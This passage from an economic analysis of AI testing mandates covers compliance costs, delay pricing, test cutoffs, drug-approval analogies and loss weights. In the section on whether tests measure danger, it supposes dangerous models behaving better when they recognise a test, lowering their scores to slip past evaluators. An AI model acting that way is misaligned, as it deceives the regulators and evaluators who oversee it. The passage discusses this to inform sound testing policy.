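Critics think such estimates are too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, points out that small companies would hire consultants, and at $148 an hour the risk assessment would cost $17,760. He also asked three chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours, and their answers ranged from 90 to 580. This is weak evidence because nothing ties the answers to what any company did. His ten-year total of $4 billion to $7 billion for the risk assessments does not follow from the official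 inputs, which give $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each of the next nine, or less than $800 million in total.

The regulator later narrowed the rules, which took effect in January 2026. The narrower rules and a change to the baseline cut the estimated ten-year cost of the whole package from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Of the $4.8 billion, $621 million is for risk assessments, $448 million is for automated decisions, and most of the rest is for cybersecurity audits. The main change for automated decisions was in coverage, with the agency now expecting 10% of businesses to have to comply, down from an average of 58% across the economists' three scenarios.

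The agency also estimated $282 billion in benefits, all from avoided cybercrime. That is $96 billion more than its earlier estimate, even though the agency had delayed the audits and made them less demanding. Its cost estimate is easier to believe because readers can check the hours and wages.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the cost of complying with the draft AI Act at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Verifying compliance would add another 2–5%. For an average high-risk system costing €170,000, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification €3,000 to €7,500. These estimates exclude the duties later added for general-purpose models, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of testing the most capable ones.

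According to DataGuidance, a study for the European Commission put compliance at about 17% of investment, or roughly €30,000 a year for an average product. A paper by the Center for Data Innovation, part of the US think tank ITIF (2021), used the 17% to predict a cost of more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), by the researchers who had led the original study, objected that the paper had applied the percentage to all AI spending, although the study assumed that the rules would cover only about 10% of systems. The 17% was also for a company that met none of the requirements already, and most companies would meet some.

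Mueller, who wrote the think tank's paper, told Tech Monitor in reply that if companies already did most of this work, the law was hardly needed. The Commission answered that the public's safety and rights should not depend on companies' good will. Both points can be right. If careful developers already run most of the required tests, most of the mandate's benefits and much of its cost would come from careless ones.

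The official European figures may still be too low. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to simplify the Act, estimates possible savings of €297 million to €433 million. That is close to the Commission's original estimate of the total cost, although the two may not cover the same duties. An industry opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, cites a German trade association's figure of €300,000 a year in operating costs.

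For the largest developers, a closer guide is a US reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden. It would have required quarterly reports on the most advanced models and computing clusters, and the department expected at most 15 companies to spend 5,000 hours a year on it between them. That is 333 hours each. Business groups said this was far too low, and one technology executive whom Rinehart cites guessed $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Even at the top of that range, 15 companies would spend only $12 million. (An incident-reporting duty has its own filing costs.)

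### Pricing a 30-day wait

Some bills would set a 30-day review before release. The cost of such a wait is

extra months of waiting × monthly value to users × share lost × (1 − chance that a rival fills the gap)

The monthly value should include only what users gain over the models they already have. For the medical model in the earlier example, that is $15 million of the $60 million that hospitals would save in 30 days.

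Some of that $15 million is only delayed. A hospital can sort a backlog of old records next month instead, and at a discount rate of 3% a year, waiting a month costs only about 0.25% of the value. But a patient who needs a diagnosis this month can't wait. If 60% of the value is lost, the cost is $9 million. If there is also a one in three chance that a competitor's model does the job in the meantime, the expected cost falls to $6 million, a tenth of the full $60 million.

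The developer may lose much more than this, because customers who switch to a rival may never return. But most of that loss is the rival's gain, so it doesn't belong in C. It explains why developers object so strongly to delays that cost society little.

Rival models not subject to mandatory testing also lower e, so an analyst who counts their reduction of C must also count their reduction of e.

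The number of extra months is the easiest input to change. Developers have other work to do before a release, such as preparing servers, writing documentation and running their own checks. If that work takes 25 days and the required test can run at the same time, a 30-day test adds only five days, and the cost in the hospital example falls from $6 million to $1 million. The computer runs can often go in parallel, so people probably spend much of a 30-day review interpreting the results.

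Testing in parallel has a limit, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release. Results for an early version may not hold for the final one, so evaluators may have to repeat the tests. The repeats cost money, but this still saves time compared with waiting for the final version. If a month's delay costs $25 million and each round of testing costs $2.35 million, three extra rounds that shortened the wait by 25 days would cost about $7 million and save about $21 million.

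### Models that never arrive

Joshua Levine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025) that lost innovation is the main danger of AI rules. Society loses the output that the rules prevent in the short run and, over time, products that are never developed, which might include a life-saving drug. He especially criticizes rules that would require approval whenever a developer alters a model or uses it for a new task, because they would delay each improvement.

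Levine gives no monetary estimate of these losses. His main evidence is a comparison between the United States and Europe, which he says regulates technology too cautiously. Of the 50 largest technology companies, 36 are American and 3 European, and venture capital investment in US start-ups in 2023 was 165% higher than in the EU. The AI Act can't have caused that gap, since it entered into force only in August 2024. Europe also differs in its capital markets, its languages and much else. Levine's general point is still sound, because an analyst who counts only billed costs will miss the products that nobody builds, which are as hard to observe as disasters that never happen.

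Compliance costs are most likely to deter small companies. The Commission put the average yearly value added of a small or medium-sized European business at €174,000. According to CEPS, setting up a complete quality management system, which the AI Act requires of companies that provide high-risk AI, could cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. A small company that had to build one from scratch might reasonably give up. A developer that has spent $1 billion on training won't abandon its model over a $2 million test, although it may keep it out of a market where the rules are uncertain or approval is slow.

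The table below adds up C for a mandate that covers ten releases a year by 15 large developers. The figures for delay and abandoned models are invented. They are based on the assumptions that a new model is worth $200 million a month more to users than existing ones, that a quarter of that value is lost during a delay, and that a rival fills the gap half the time. Another assumption is a 2% chance that the mandate stops a release altogether, which would lose a year's value, again halved because of rivals.

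| Part of C | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 10 × $2.35 million | $24 million |
| Staff and paperwork | 15 × $815,500 | $12 million |
| Delay of one month | 10 × $25 million | $250 million |
| Models never released | 10 × 2% × $1.2 billion | $240 million |
| Total | | $526 million |

(A test can also block a safe model by mistake, which would add to the last row.)

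If the mandate cuts the probability of a $100 billion disaster by a fifth, it breaks even when that probability would otherwise be 2.6% a year, or once in 38 years. Counting only tests and paperwork would lower the break-even probability to 0.18%, or about once in 550 years. Supporters and critics of testing can therefore accept the same published costs but disagree about the threshold by a factor of almost 15, depending on which costs they count.

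Critics could also argue for a much higher value than $200 million a month. Levine cites forecasts that AI will raise world output by 2% to 10% within a few years. Even 2% of a $100 trillion world economy is about $167 billion a month. If 1% of that depended on each new release, the ten one-month delays would cost about $2.1 billion a year, and the yearly chance of disaster would have to be 10% for the mandate's benefits to cover the cost of delay alone. If testing overlapped with other work and added only five days to each release, the required chance would fall to 1.7%.

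## What a test is worth when it can be wrong

Most of the break-even examples so far have assumed that a testing mandate cuts the probability of disaster by a fifth. But a mandate doesn't cut it at all if nobody acts on the test results, and the money spent on testing is also wasted if the regulator would have made the same decision whatever the results.

A test that changes decisions will sometimes change them for the worse. A false alarm holds back a safe model, and a miss lets a dangerous one be released. Most tests produce a score, such as the share of dangerous tasks that a model completes, and the regulator must choose a cutoff above which it blocks a model. A lower cutoff catches more dangerous models but also blocks more safe ones. The cutoff therefore affects both e, the share of the risk that the mandate removes, and C, the mandate's cost.

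### Choosing the cutoff

Signal detection theory shows how to find the cutoff with the lowest expected cost. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies it to decisions about AI. In the simplest version, the scores of safe models form a bell curve centred on 0, and the scores of dangerous models form a curve of the same width centred on a higher number, d'. This number, called the test's discriminability, measures how well the test separates the two groups, in standard deviations.

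If d' is 0, the curves coincide and the test is no better than a coin toss. In a randomly chosen pair of one safe and one dangerous model, the dangerous one scores higher 76% of the time when d' is 1 and 98% of the time when d' is 3.

Lowering the cutoff slightly blocks a few more dangerous models and a few more safe ones. At the best cutoff, x*, the gain from the former exactly equals the loss from the latter. Solving for that point gives

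x* = (1/d') × [ln(cost of false alarm / cost of miss) + ln(P(safe) / P(dangerous)) + d'²/2]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and P(safe) and P(dangerous) are the shares of safe and dangerous models before testing. The cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is to block a safe model than to release it. The cost of a miss is how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block it. If the two costs are equal and half of all models are dangerous, both logarithms are zero and the cutoff is halfway between the curves. The cutoff falls as the cost of a miss rises, and it rises as the share of dangerous models falls.

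Suppose 1% of models are dangerous and a miss causes 1,000 times as much loss as a false alarm. Without a test, the regulator would block every model, because releasing them all would cause an average loss of 10 false alarms per model (1% of 1,000), compared with 0.99 for blocking them all. The value of a test is therefore the benefit of the safe models it lets through, minus the damage from the dangerous ones it misses.

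With a d' of 1, the best cutoff is −1.81, well below the average score of a safe model. The rule blocks about 97% of safe models and misses 0.25% of dangerous ones. Its expected cost per model is 0.98 times the cost of a false alarm, and the test is worth 0.01 in the same units. With a d' of 3, the cutoff is 0.73, the rule blocks about 23% of safe models, and the test is worth 0.64.

The table gives the best rule for these two cases and three others, with costs and values in units of one false alarm.

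| Share dangerous | Cost of a miss | d' | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models missed | Value of test per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 | 97% | 0.25% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 3 | 23% | 1.2% | 0.64 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 3 | 31% | 0.6% | 0.56 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 31% | 31% | 0.38 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3 | 7% | 7% | 0.87 |

A loss weight of 2 would double the cost of a miss and raise the strong test's false alarms from 23% to 31%. A test is worth most to a regulator who would otherwise be undecided, so the weak test gains most when danger is rarer. At a 0.1% chance of danger, blocking everything and releasing everything cost almost the same, so even a poor test can change the decision.

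We can convert these values to dollars using the previous section's figure of $25 million for a month's delay to one model. Suppose a blocked model is delayed by a month and the developer uses that time to make it safe. A miss then costs $25 billion, which equals the expected loss from a dangerous model with a one in four chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The weak test is worth about $250,000 per model and the strong one about $16 million. If a thorough evaluation costs $2.35 million, only the strong test is worth buying.

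### From the cutoff to e

The answer changes if the developer can't repair a blocked model and never releases it. In the previous section's example, losing a release cost $1.2 billion, so a $25 billion miss now costs only about 21 times as much as a false alarm. Without a test, the best policy is to allow every release, as governments mostly do today. The test's value now comes from the dangerous models it catches.

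Suppose developers release ten models a year. If 1% are dangerous and each dangerous model has a one in four chance of causing the disaster, the probability of disaster is 2.5% a year and the expected damage is $2.5 billion a year.

With a d' of 3, the best rule catches 84% of dangerous models, which prevents $2.1 billion of expected damage a year. It also blocks 2.2% of safe models, which costs $258 million. After the mandate's other costs of $526 million, society gains about $1.3 billion a year.

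With a d' of 1, the best rule catches only 14% of dangerous models and prevents $362 million of expected damage. False alarms cost $235 million, and once the other costs are included, society loses about $400 million a year. Only the other test justifies the mandate, even though both could have the same price and legal text.

A high e doesn't prove that a test is good. In the first example, the weak test caught a slightly larger share of dangerous models than the strong one, because its rule blocked nearly every model. An agency that reports how many dangerous models its tests would catch should also report how many safe ones they would block.

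The detection rate is only one factor in e. If the mandate covers the developers responsible for 80% of the danger, the tests catch 84% of dangerous models, and developers or officials act on 90% of the bad results, then e is 0.80 × 0.84 × 0.90, or about 60%.

### Block, wait or release

Kaivanto divides the possible situations into three zones. When misses are very costly and the test is weak, the best cutoff is so low that almost any score leads to a block. In the first example, a test with a d' of 0.5 would let through about six safe models in a million, so the regulator might as well block at once. When false alarms dominate, the best cutoff is so high that almost any score leads to release. Between these extremes the score still matters, and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

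The block zone corresponds to a mild form of the precautionary principle, under which officials need not wait for scientific certainty before acting. The release zone corresponds to a mild form of the innovation principle, under which officials should count everything society loses when they stop a new product. Kaivanto's main point is that one regulator can hold both principles. The costs, the probabilities and d' determine which one applies.

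The middle zone is less clear than the other two. The formula gives only two answers for any particular score, block or release, so the case for waiting has to come from the chance that a better test will exist later. Kaivanto handles this by adding the lost chance to decide later to the cost of a miss. (Release can also be irreversible, a reason for caution in itself.)

The zones suggest why people who distrust the testers hold such extreme views. They think d' is 0, so the best policy for them is to block every model or release every model, whatever the test results. Someone who thinks the expected cost of misses is slightly larger than that of false alarms will want to block them all, and someone who thinks it is slightly smaller will want to release them all.

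The costs in the formula also depend on how the regulator responds to a bad result, as the difference between a month's delay and a lost model showed. Kaivanto would have officials do the calculation for each possible response and then compare the responses by benefit-cost analysis. They should include the harm that a response itself causes. When countries phased out the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, some substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, and some cost many times more. Users of a blocked AI model may likewise switch to an untested one, which raises the cutoff both by raising the cost of a false alarm and by reducing the benefit of a correct block.

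Kaivanto doesn't think the model fits general-purpose AI, because such AI has too many open-ended uses for anyone to list the costs of each error. This is a serious limit, since most proposed testing mandates cover general-purpose models. A regulator can partly avoid it by applying the formula to one specific danger at a time, such as help with making a pathogen. But then e measures only the reduction in that danger, and an analyst can't multiply it by the probability of AI disasters in general.

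### How drug regulators could set their thresholds

Drug approval is the best-studied case of a mandatory test that can be wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually requires a trial in which half of the patients receive the drug and half receive a placebo or the existing treatment. By convention, an ineffective drug may have at most a 2.5% chance of passing the trial by luck. This limit, called the significance level, corresponds to the miss rate of an AI test, because both are rates at which something that should fail passes.

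The same 2.5% significance level applies to mild and deadly diseases. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the level would be if it depended on how much harm each kind of error does. An earlier version with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), gives the method and the results for 25 leading causes of death.

They measured the harm of rejecting an effective drug by the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate severity, they added the deaths from the disease to the years that patients lost to disability, and divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The harm of approving an ineffective drug was its side effects, which they put at 0.07 per patient for every disease. They assumed an even chance that a drug works.

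Running the trial can also harm patients. Those in the trial may take a harmful drug, and each additional participant delays an effective drug for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo searched for the combination of trial size and significance level with the lowest total expected cost. The table shows some of their results.

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
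| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The conventional level is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, because patients who will soon die without treatment lose little by trying a drug that doesn't work. It is too lax for prostate cancer, which already has good treatments. The 2019 version puts the best level at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

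The cutoff formula gives almost the same answers when applied to approval instead of blocking. For the pancreatic cancer trial, which has a d' of about 2.8, the formula gives a significance level of 27.5% with equal prior probabilities and losses of 0.07 and 0.71. For prostate cancer it gives 1.2%.

In these trials, a regulator can raise discriminability (d') by requiring more patients. It grows with the square root of the sample size, so doubling it takes four times as many patients. Repeating an AI test also reduces random errors, but not errors that recur in every run, such as those caused by a badly designed question.

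The method also depends on numbers that are easy to dispute. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug is useless were 80% instead of 50%, the best significance level for the same trial would fall to about 14%. Drug regulators can use earlier trials to estimate this chance. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, welcomes the FDA's description of prior probabilities as pre-study information instead of subjective beliefs. AI regulators have no record of past approvals from which to estimate the share of dangerous models, and no equivalent of the disease statistics used to estimate the costs.

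Regulators could still work backwards from a cutoff to the assumptions that would justify it, as Montazerhodjat and Lo did for the FDA. The conventional 2.5% level, in a trial that detects 90% of effective drugs, would be best for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. Similarly, if an AI regulator has a test with a d' of 3, believes that 1% of models are dangerous and accepts a 5% rate of false alarms, it is acting as though a miss is only 64 times as bad as a false alarm. Officials who think a miss is much worse should lower the cutoff.

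A test also affects which products companies submit. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) argues that the FDA's significance level should depend on what the trial costs a company relative to the profit from approval. If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, a company can expect to profit from testing a useless drug whenever its chance of passing by luck is above 5%. The paper recommends setting the level at a quarter of that ratio, in this case 1.25%, which would keep ineffective drugs below 25% of those approved.

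AI tests cost so little relative to a leading model's revenue that the price would not deter developers from trying again after a failure. If a test misses a dangerous model 10% of the time and the developer can resubmit it with small changes, the model has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. A mandate should therefore count failed attempts, or require a stronger test after each one.

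Drug approval also depends on conditions that AI may not meet. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that drug regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and that trials are large enough to estimate how often those harms occur. The product is a particular molecule, and drugs are hard to develop and sell in secret. For the most advanced AI, even the regulated product is hard to define, many different actors shape how people use it, and some possible harms have no known probability.

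But approval rules can reduce risk in a way that a detection rate doesn't capture. Carpenter and Ezell note that companies test more when a regulator with a higher standard than their own can refuse the product. A developer might fix or abandon a dangerous model before submitting it. The official test would then catch few dangerous models, and an analyst who counted only those would underestimate e.

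### A limited trial before full release

A regulator can also learn about a model by releasing it to a few people first. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses a two-stage rule. In the first stage, the regulator allows full release if the expected harm is low enough, and otherwise limits the model to a trial with a set number of users. In the second, it uses the trial results to decide whether to approve the model for everyone or withdraw it.

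Economists usually suggest taxing activities that harm other people, so that the producer takes the harm into account. In this model, a tax equal to the damage works if the developer and society agree about the risk, but fails if the developer is more optimistic. Suppose an AI model would earn its developer $5 billion but would do $200 billion of damage if it turned out to be dangerous. Society thinks the chance of that is 5%, so it expects $10 billion of damage and would prefer no release. The developer thinks the chance is 1%, so it expects to pay $2 billion in tax and releases the model.

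Limited liability makes this worse. If the developer has only $20 billion to lose, its expected payment is $1 billion even if it agrees with society on the 5% probability.

The regulator could instead charge the tax before release, based on its estimate of the harm. But the correct amount also depends on the developer's beliefs, because a developer that is too optimistic about its own exposure or about what a trial will show needs a higher tax. The regulator can't observe those beliefs, and if it asks, the developer gains by pretending to be pessimistic. So it can only set a tax that suits the average developer, which leads some developers to run trials that are too large and others too small.

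A cap on the number of users avoids the problem because it binds all developers equally, whatever they believe. In the model, the two-stage rule achieves the best possible outcome, even with limited liability.

In the example above, a trial with 1% of users would have an expected net cost of $50 million, which is 1% of the difference between $10 billion of expected damage and $5 billion of benefits. If the trial caught every dangerous model, the regulator would approve the model 95% of the time, for an expected gain of $4.75 billion. If it caught 80% of dangerous models, the gain would be $2.8 billion. If it caught only half, a clean result would lower the chance of danger from 5% to 2.6%. The expected damage would then be $5.1 billion, still more than the benefit, so the regulator would refuse the model with or without the trial.

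Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a limited trial. They predict that developers who bear some of the harm will sometimes run such trials without a mandate, as Anthropic did, but will include more users than society would want because they ignore most of the harm to other people.

The mathematics is sound, but the assumptions favour the rule. The model measures success by the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is wrong about the risk, the outcome is best only by its own standard. The model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. This is reasonable for fraud or addictive products, but a single user could start a pandemic. If a developer chooses trustworthy users for the trial, misuse will be rare whether or not the AI model is dangerous.

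The regulator must also be able to withdraw the model. If release is irreversible, the rule reduces to a single decision to allow the model if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm and forbid it otherwise. Release is irreversible when anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The regulator could still require the developer to run a trial on its own servers before publishing them.

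### Do AI tests measure the danger?

The value of every rule above depends on d', and nobody can calculate d' from the test alone. Calculating it also requires evidence that models with high scores go on to do more harm than models with low scores.

Before a test's accuracy matters, the test has to cover the right dangers. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared six widely used public benchmarks with the dangers that developers must assess under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. They used a language model to classify 194,955 questions and had human experts label a sample of 597 to check the results. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

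For those dangers, the six benchmarks have a d' of about 0, except to the extent that general ability goes along with dangerous ability. This result may not apply to developers' own safety tests, because the sample was mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning and left out specialist evaluations such as the biology tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use. But it does show that a law can't simply require good results on standard benchmarks. If tests catch 84% of the dangerous models they are designed for but cover only half of the danger, e can't be higher than 42%.

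Prandi and colleagues also review evidence that test scores can mislead. Some models have memorised test questions that appeared in their training data. Scores on safety benchmarks often rise with a model's general ability, so a model can seem safer when it has only become more capable.

Models that behave better when they recognise a test are a greater danger. Suppose that in the first example the regulator believes d' is 3 and sets the cutoff at 0.73, but dangerous models can lower their scores enough that the real d' is 2. The rule now misses 10% of dangerous models instead of 1.2%. Its expected loss rises to 1.25 false alarms per model, compared with 0.99 for blocking every model, so a regulator that overestimates its test can do worse than one with no test. If the regulator knew that d' was 2, it would lower the cutoff and block 56% of safe models, and the test would still be worth 0.28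 false alarms per model.

The most direct check of a test would be to compare its scores with what happens after release, but dangerous models are too rare for this to work quickly. With ten releases a year and 1% of them dangerous, one dangerous model would come out every ten years on average. Researchers would have to use more common harms, such as fraud or computer break-ins, and assume that tests predicting these harms also predict disasters.

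Planting dangerous models among safe ones, as suggested earlier for measuring e, would give an answer sooner. If evaluators who don't know which models are dangerous catch all 29 planted ones, a regulator can be 95% confident that the test catches at least 90% of models of that kind. The regulator would also need to count the safe models that the evaluators wrongly flagged. A planted model has a danger that its makers chose and understood, so a test will probably do worse on a danger that nobody expected.

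## How much more a loss should count than a gain

The 2.5% annual break-even probability for the $500 million mandate is based on a loss weight, λ, of 1. With a λ of 2, a regulator would spend up to $2 to prevent $1 of expected damage.

There are three reasons to set λ above 1. People may feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A loss also leaves them poorer, and a dollar matters more to a poorer person. Finally, a legislature may want to favor safety when costs and benefits are close. Each reason supports a different number, and a regulator who multiplied the numbers could count the same concern twice.

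### Loss aversion

Many people refuse a coin toss that would cost them $100 on tails unless heads pays about $200. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this pattern loss aversion. In 1992 they estimated from a small experiment with graduate students that a loss typically weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

Later estimates are mostly lower. In 2024, Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the average between 1.8 and 2.1. Lukasz Walasek and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from a smaller set of gambling experiments and got about 1.3. Most such experiments involve small sums of money, so they are weak evidence about how people weigh disasters.

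Economists find a similar gap when they ask people to put prices on things. Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay for an improvement, and willingness to accept is the least they would take as compensation for a loss. *Gain and Loss Domains and the Choice of Welfare Measure* (Knetsch, Riyanto and Zong, 2012) describes an experiment in which people would pay an average of $5.60 for a 50% chance of winning $20, while the same people wanted $10.87 to give it up.

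A review of about 200 studies found a median ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay above 2.5. The average was much higher because some studies report very high ratios. Knetsch and his co-authors put it at 6.7. *Rational Benefit Assessment for an Irrational World* (Viscusi and Gayer, 2016) gives 7.2 for the same review, and 3.3 for a 2014 analysis that used a geometric mean, which gives extreme ratios less influence.

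Part of the gap has ordinary explanations. People can't pay more than they have, but they can demand any amount of compensation in a survey. Robinson and Hammitt (2010) point out in *Behavioral Economics and the Conduct of Benefit-Cost Analysis* that some people also name a huge sum because they object to the question. Standard economic theory also predicts a large gap for public goods that have no private substitute. Nobody can buy a replacement for a functioning power grid the way they could for a lost coffee mug.

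### Is a safety rule a gain or a smaller loss?

Government analysts nearly always use willingness to pay. Knetsch and his co-authors think this is a mistake for most safety rules, because the right measure depends on what people regard as normal. Drivers stuck behind an overturned truck think of an open road as normal. Clearing the wreck therefore reduces a loss, and its value is the compensation the drivers would require to leave the road blocked. What they would pay to have it cleared would be the right measure only if they thought of the blockage as normal.

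A study of bicycle theft shows how much this can matter. Students at a Chinese university put a money value on the difference between a 5% and a 15% risk of having a bicycle stolen. The researchers varied which risk the students thought of as normal and whether they were asked to pay or accept money.

| Question | Normal risk | Average answer (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to cut the risk from 15% to 5% | 15% | 20.19 |
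| Accept money to go without that cut | 5% | 46.49 |
| Accept money to let the risk rise from 5% to 15% | 5% | 41.59 |
| Pay to prevent that rise | 15% | 16.53 |

The change in risk is the same in all four rows, but the students valued it more than twice as highly when they thought of the lower risk as normal and named a price for giving it up. (The survey covered only 135 students, and no money changed hands.)

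Most people presumably regard a world without AI-assisted pandemics as normal. By this argument, the benefit of an AI testing mandate is the compensation they would demand to go without the mandate, which could mean a λ of 2 or more. This holds even if experts predict such disasters. Knetsch and colleagues argue that drivers know crashes happen but still think of not crashing as normal.

Viscusi and Gayer argue that before an agency applies a behavioural finding from one setting to another, it should use a "behavioral transfer" test to check whether the people, the stakes and the type of decision are similar enough. They also say that some patterns should not affect policy even if they are real. For example, many people overestimate the danger of flying, but this is no reason to make airline safety rules stricter, and regulators have biases too.

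US agencies take the value of a statistical life (VSL) mainly from wage studies, which measure the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. That pay is compensation for accepting a risk. An agency could convert the VSL into willingness to pay by dividing it by three to seven, the ratios found in surveys, which would cut a $10 million VSL to between $1.4 million and $3.3 million. No agency has done this, and it would probably be wrong. A 2014 study compared workers who moved to riskier jobs for more money with workers who moved to safer jobs for less, and found no statistically significant gap between the VSLs of the two groups.

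This is a serious problem for applying a loss-aversion weight to AI disasters, because most of the damage in the examples is deaths valued at the VSL. If the VSL already measures willingness to accept, a λ of 2 counts loss aversion twice. If wage data can't separate the two measures, as Robinson and Hammitt suggest, then nobody has measured the gap for deaths. Either way, the case for extra weight is strongest for other losses, such as property. If deaths made up $80 billion of a $100 billion disaster and only the other $20 billion counted double, the break-even probability would fall from 2.5% to 2.1%.

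Loss aversion also costs money when a government applies it repeatedly. A government with a λ of 2 that approved 100 rules, each costing $150 million and preventing $100 million of expected damage, would spend $15 billion to prevent an expected $10 billion of damage. Even voters who dislike losses might regret that expected net loss of $5 billion.

Robinson and Hammitt take a middle position. They want studies to measure what people prefer after learning about the subject and thinking it over, but they don't want analysts to decide which preferences are rational. Until better studies exist, they suggest testing how larger values would change the result. They also report evidence that people may value protection from a risk up to twice as much if they find it frightening, unfamiliar or beyond their control. AI disasters fit this description well, which is a reason to test a VSL of $20 million.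 That change raises D, the damage from a disaster, so an analyst who makes it should not also raise λ for the same reason.

### When losses make people poorer

Standard economics gives a reason for a higher λ that doesn't depend on psychology. An extra $1,000 matters more to someone who lives on $10,000 a year than to someone who lives on $100,000. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. At a common value of 2, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter of what it was.

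This gives a simple formula for λ. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the satisfaction from consuming an amount c is proportional to −1/c. Losing a share L of consumption lowers it by

1/((1 − L)c) − 1/c = (1/c) × L/(1 − L)

At the starting level, one more dollar is worth 1/c². Dividing the lost satisfaction by this converts it into dollars, and the result is cL/(1 − L). Since the person lost only cL, each dollar of the loss counts

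λ = 1/(1 − L)

times its face value.

| Loss | Share of consumption lost | λ |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, spread evenly over a $31 trillion economy | 0.3% | 1.003 |
| $1 trillion, spread evenly over the same economy | 3.2% | 1.03 |
| A fifth of consumption | 20% | 1.25 |
| Half of consumption | 50% | 2 |
| Nine tenths of consumption | 90% | 10 |

For a country the size of the United States, even a $100 billion disaster justifies almost no extra weight, as long as everyone shares the loss. If it falls only on 4 million people who each lose $25,000 of their $50,000 yearly consumption, λ is 2. But a government can compensate the victims out of general taxes, which would bring λ back towards 1. Compensation can't do this for deaths, which the VSL already covers. As the loss approaches all consumption, λ grows without limit, which is one reason the economist Charles Jones gets such large numbers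 from his models of AI catastrophe.

The same reasoning applies to the cost of a mandate. Delaying AI models costs the most if AI turns out to be very useful, and in that case people will be richer. If AI made everyone 10% richer, each dollar of forgone benefits would count for only 83 cents. This also favours the mandate, but lowers the break-even probability by at most a sixth.

### What OMB said about risk

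Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is in force again, agencies should generally assume that society is risk neutral, which amounts to a λ of 1. They have to explain why if they assume something else.

In its explanation of the 2023 version, OMB (2023) preferred to account for risk through certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people would consider as good or bad as a gamble. Suppose someone who consumes $50,000 a year has a 2.5% chance of losing half of it. The expected loss is $625, but with a relative risk aversion of 2 the person would pay up to about $1,220 to remove the risk. This certainty equivalent is almost twice the expected loss, which matches the λ of 2 in the table.

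The alternative is to change the discount rate, and the reviewers disagreed about this. Christina Romer, an economist on the review panel, thought that the two methods calculate the same thing and that companies overwhelmingly adjust the rate. She guessed "very tentatively" that an upward adjustment should be 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Another reviewer, William Pizer, suggested the 1.1-point adjustment that the government uses for its own investments.

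OMB replied that regulations differ from investments. A new bridge is most useful when the economy is doing well and traffic is heavy, so its benefits arrive when people need them least. Like insurance, many regulations do the most good in bad times, which would justify a lower rate. Kenneth Gillingham, also on the panel, thought the link between benefits and good times was probably weakly positive for many regulations but could be zero. OMB concluded that it did not even know whether the average adjustment should be positive or negative, and recommended no default.

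For a rule that prevents a disaster decades from now, it matters whether the risk adjustment raises or lowers the discount rate. Adding 1.1 points to OMB's 2% rate reduces the present value of $1 billion in thirty years from $552 million to $400 million, while subtracting one point raises it to $742 million. An AI safety rule is more like insurance than a bridge, so an upward adjustment would be hard to justify. Analysts who use certainty equivalents avoid the question by adjusting the damage instead of the rate.

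### Weights chosen by law

Legislators and courts can also choose a λ without claiming that it measures anyone's preferences. In the best-known example, British employers must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable," and some courts have held that they must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

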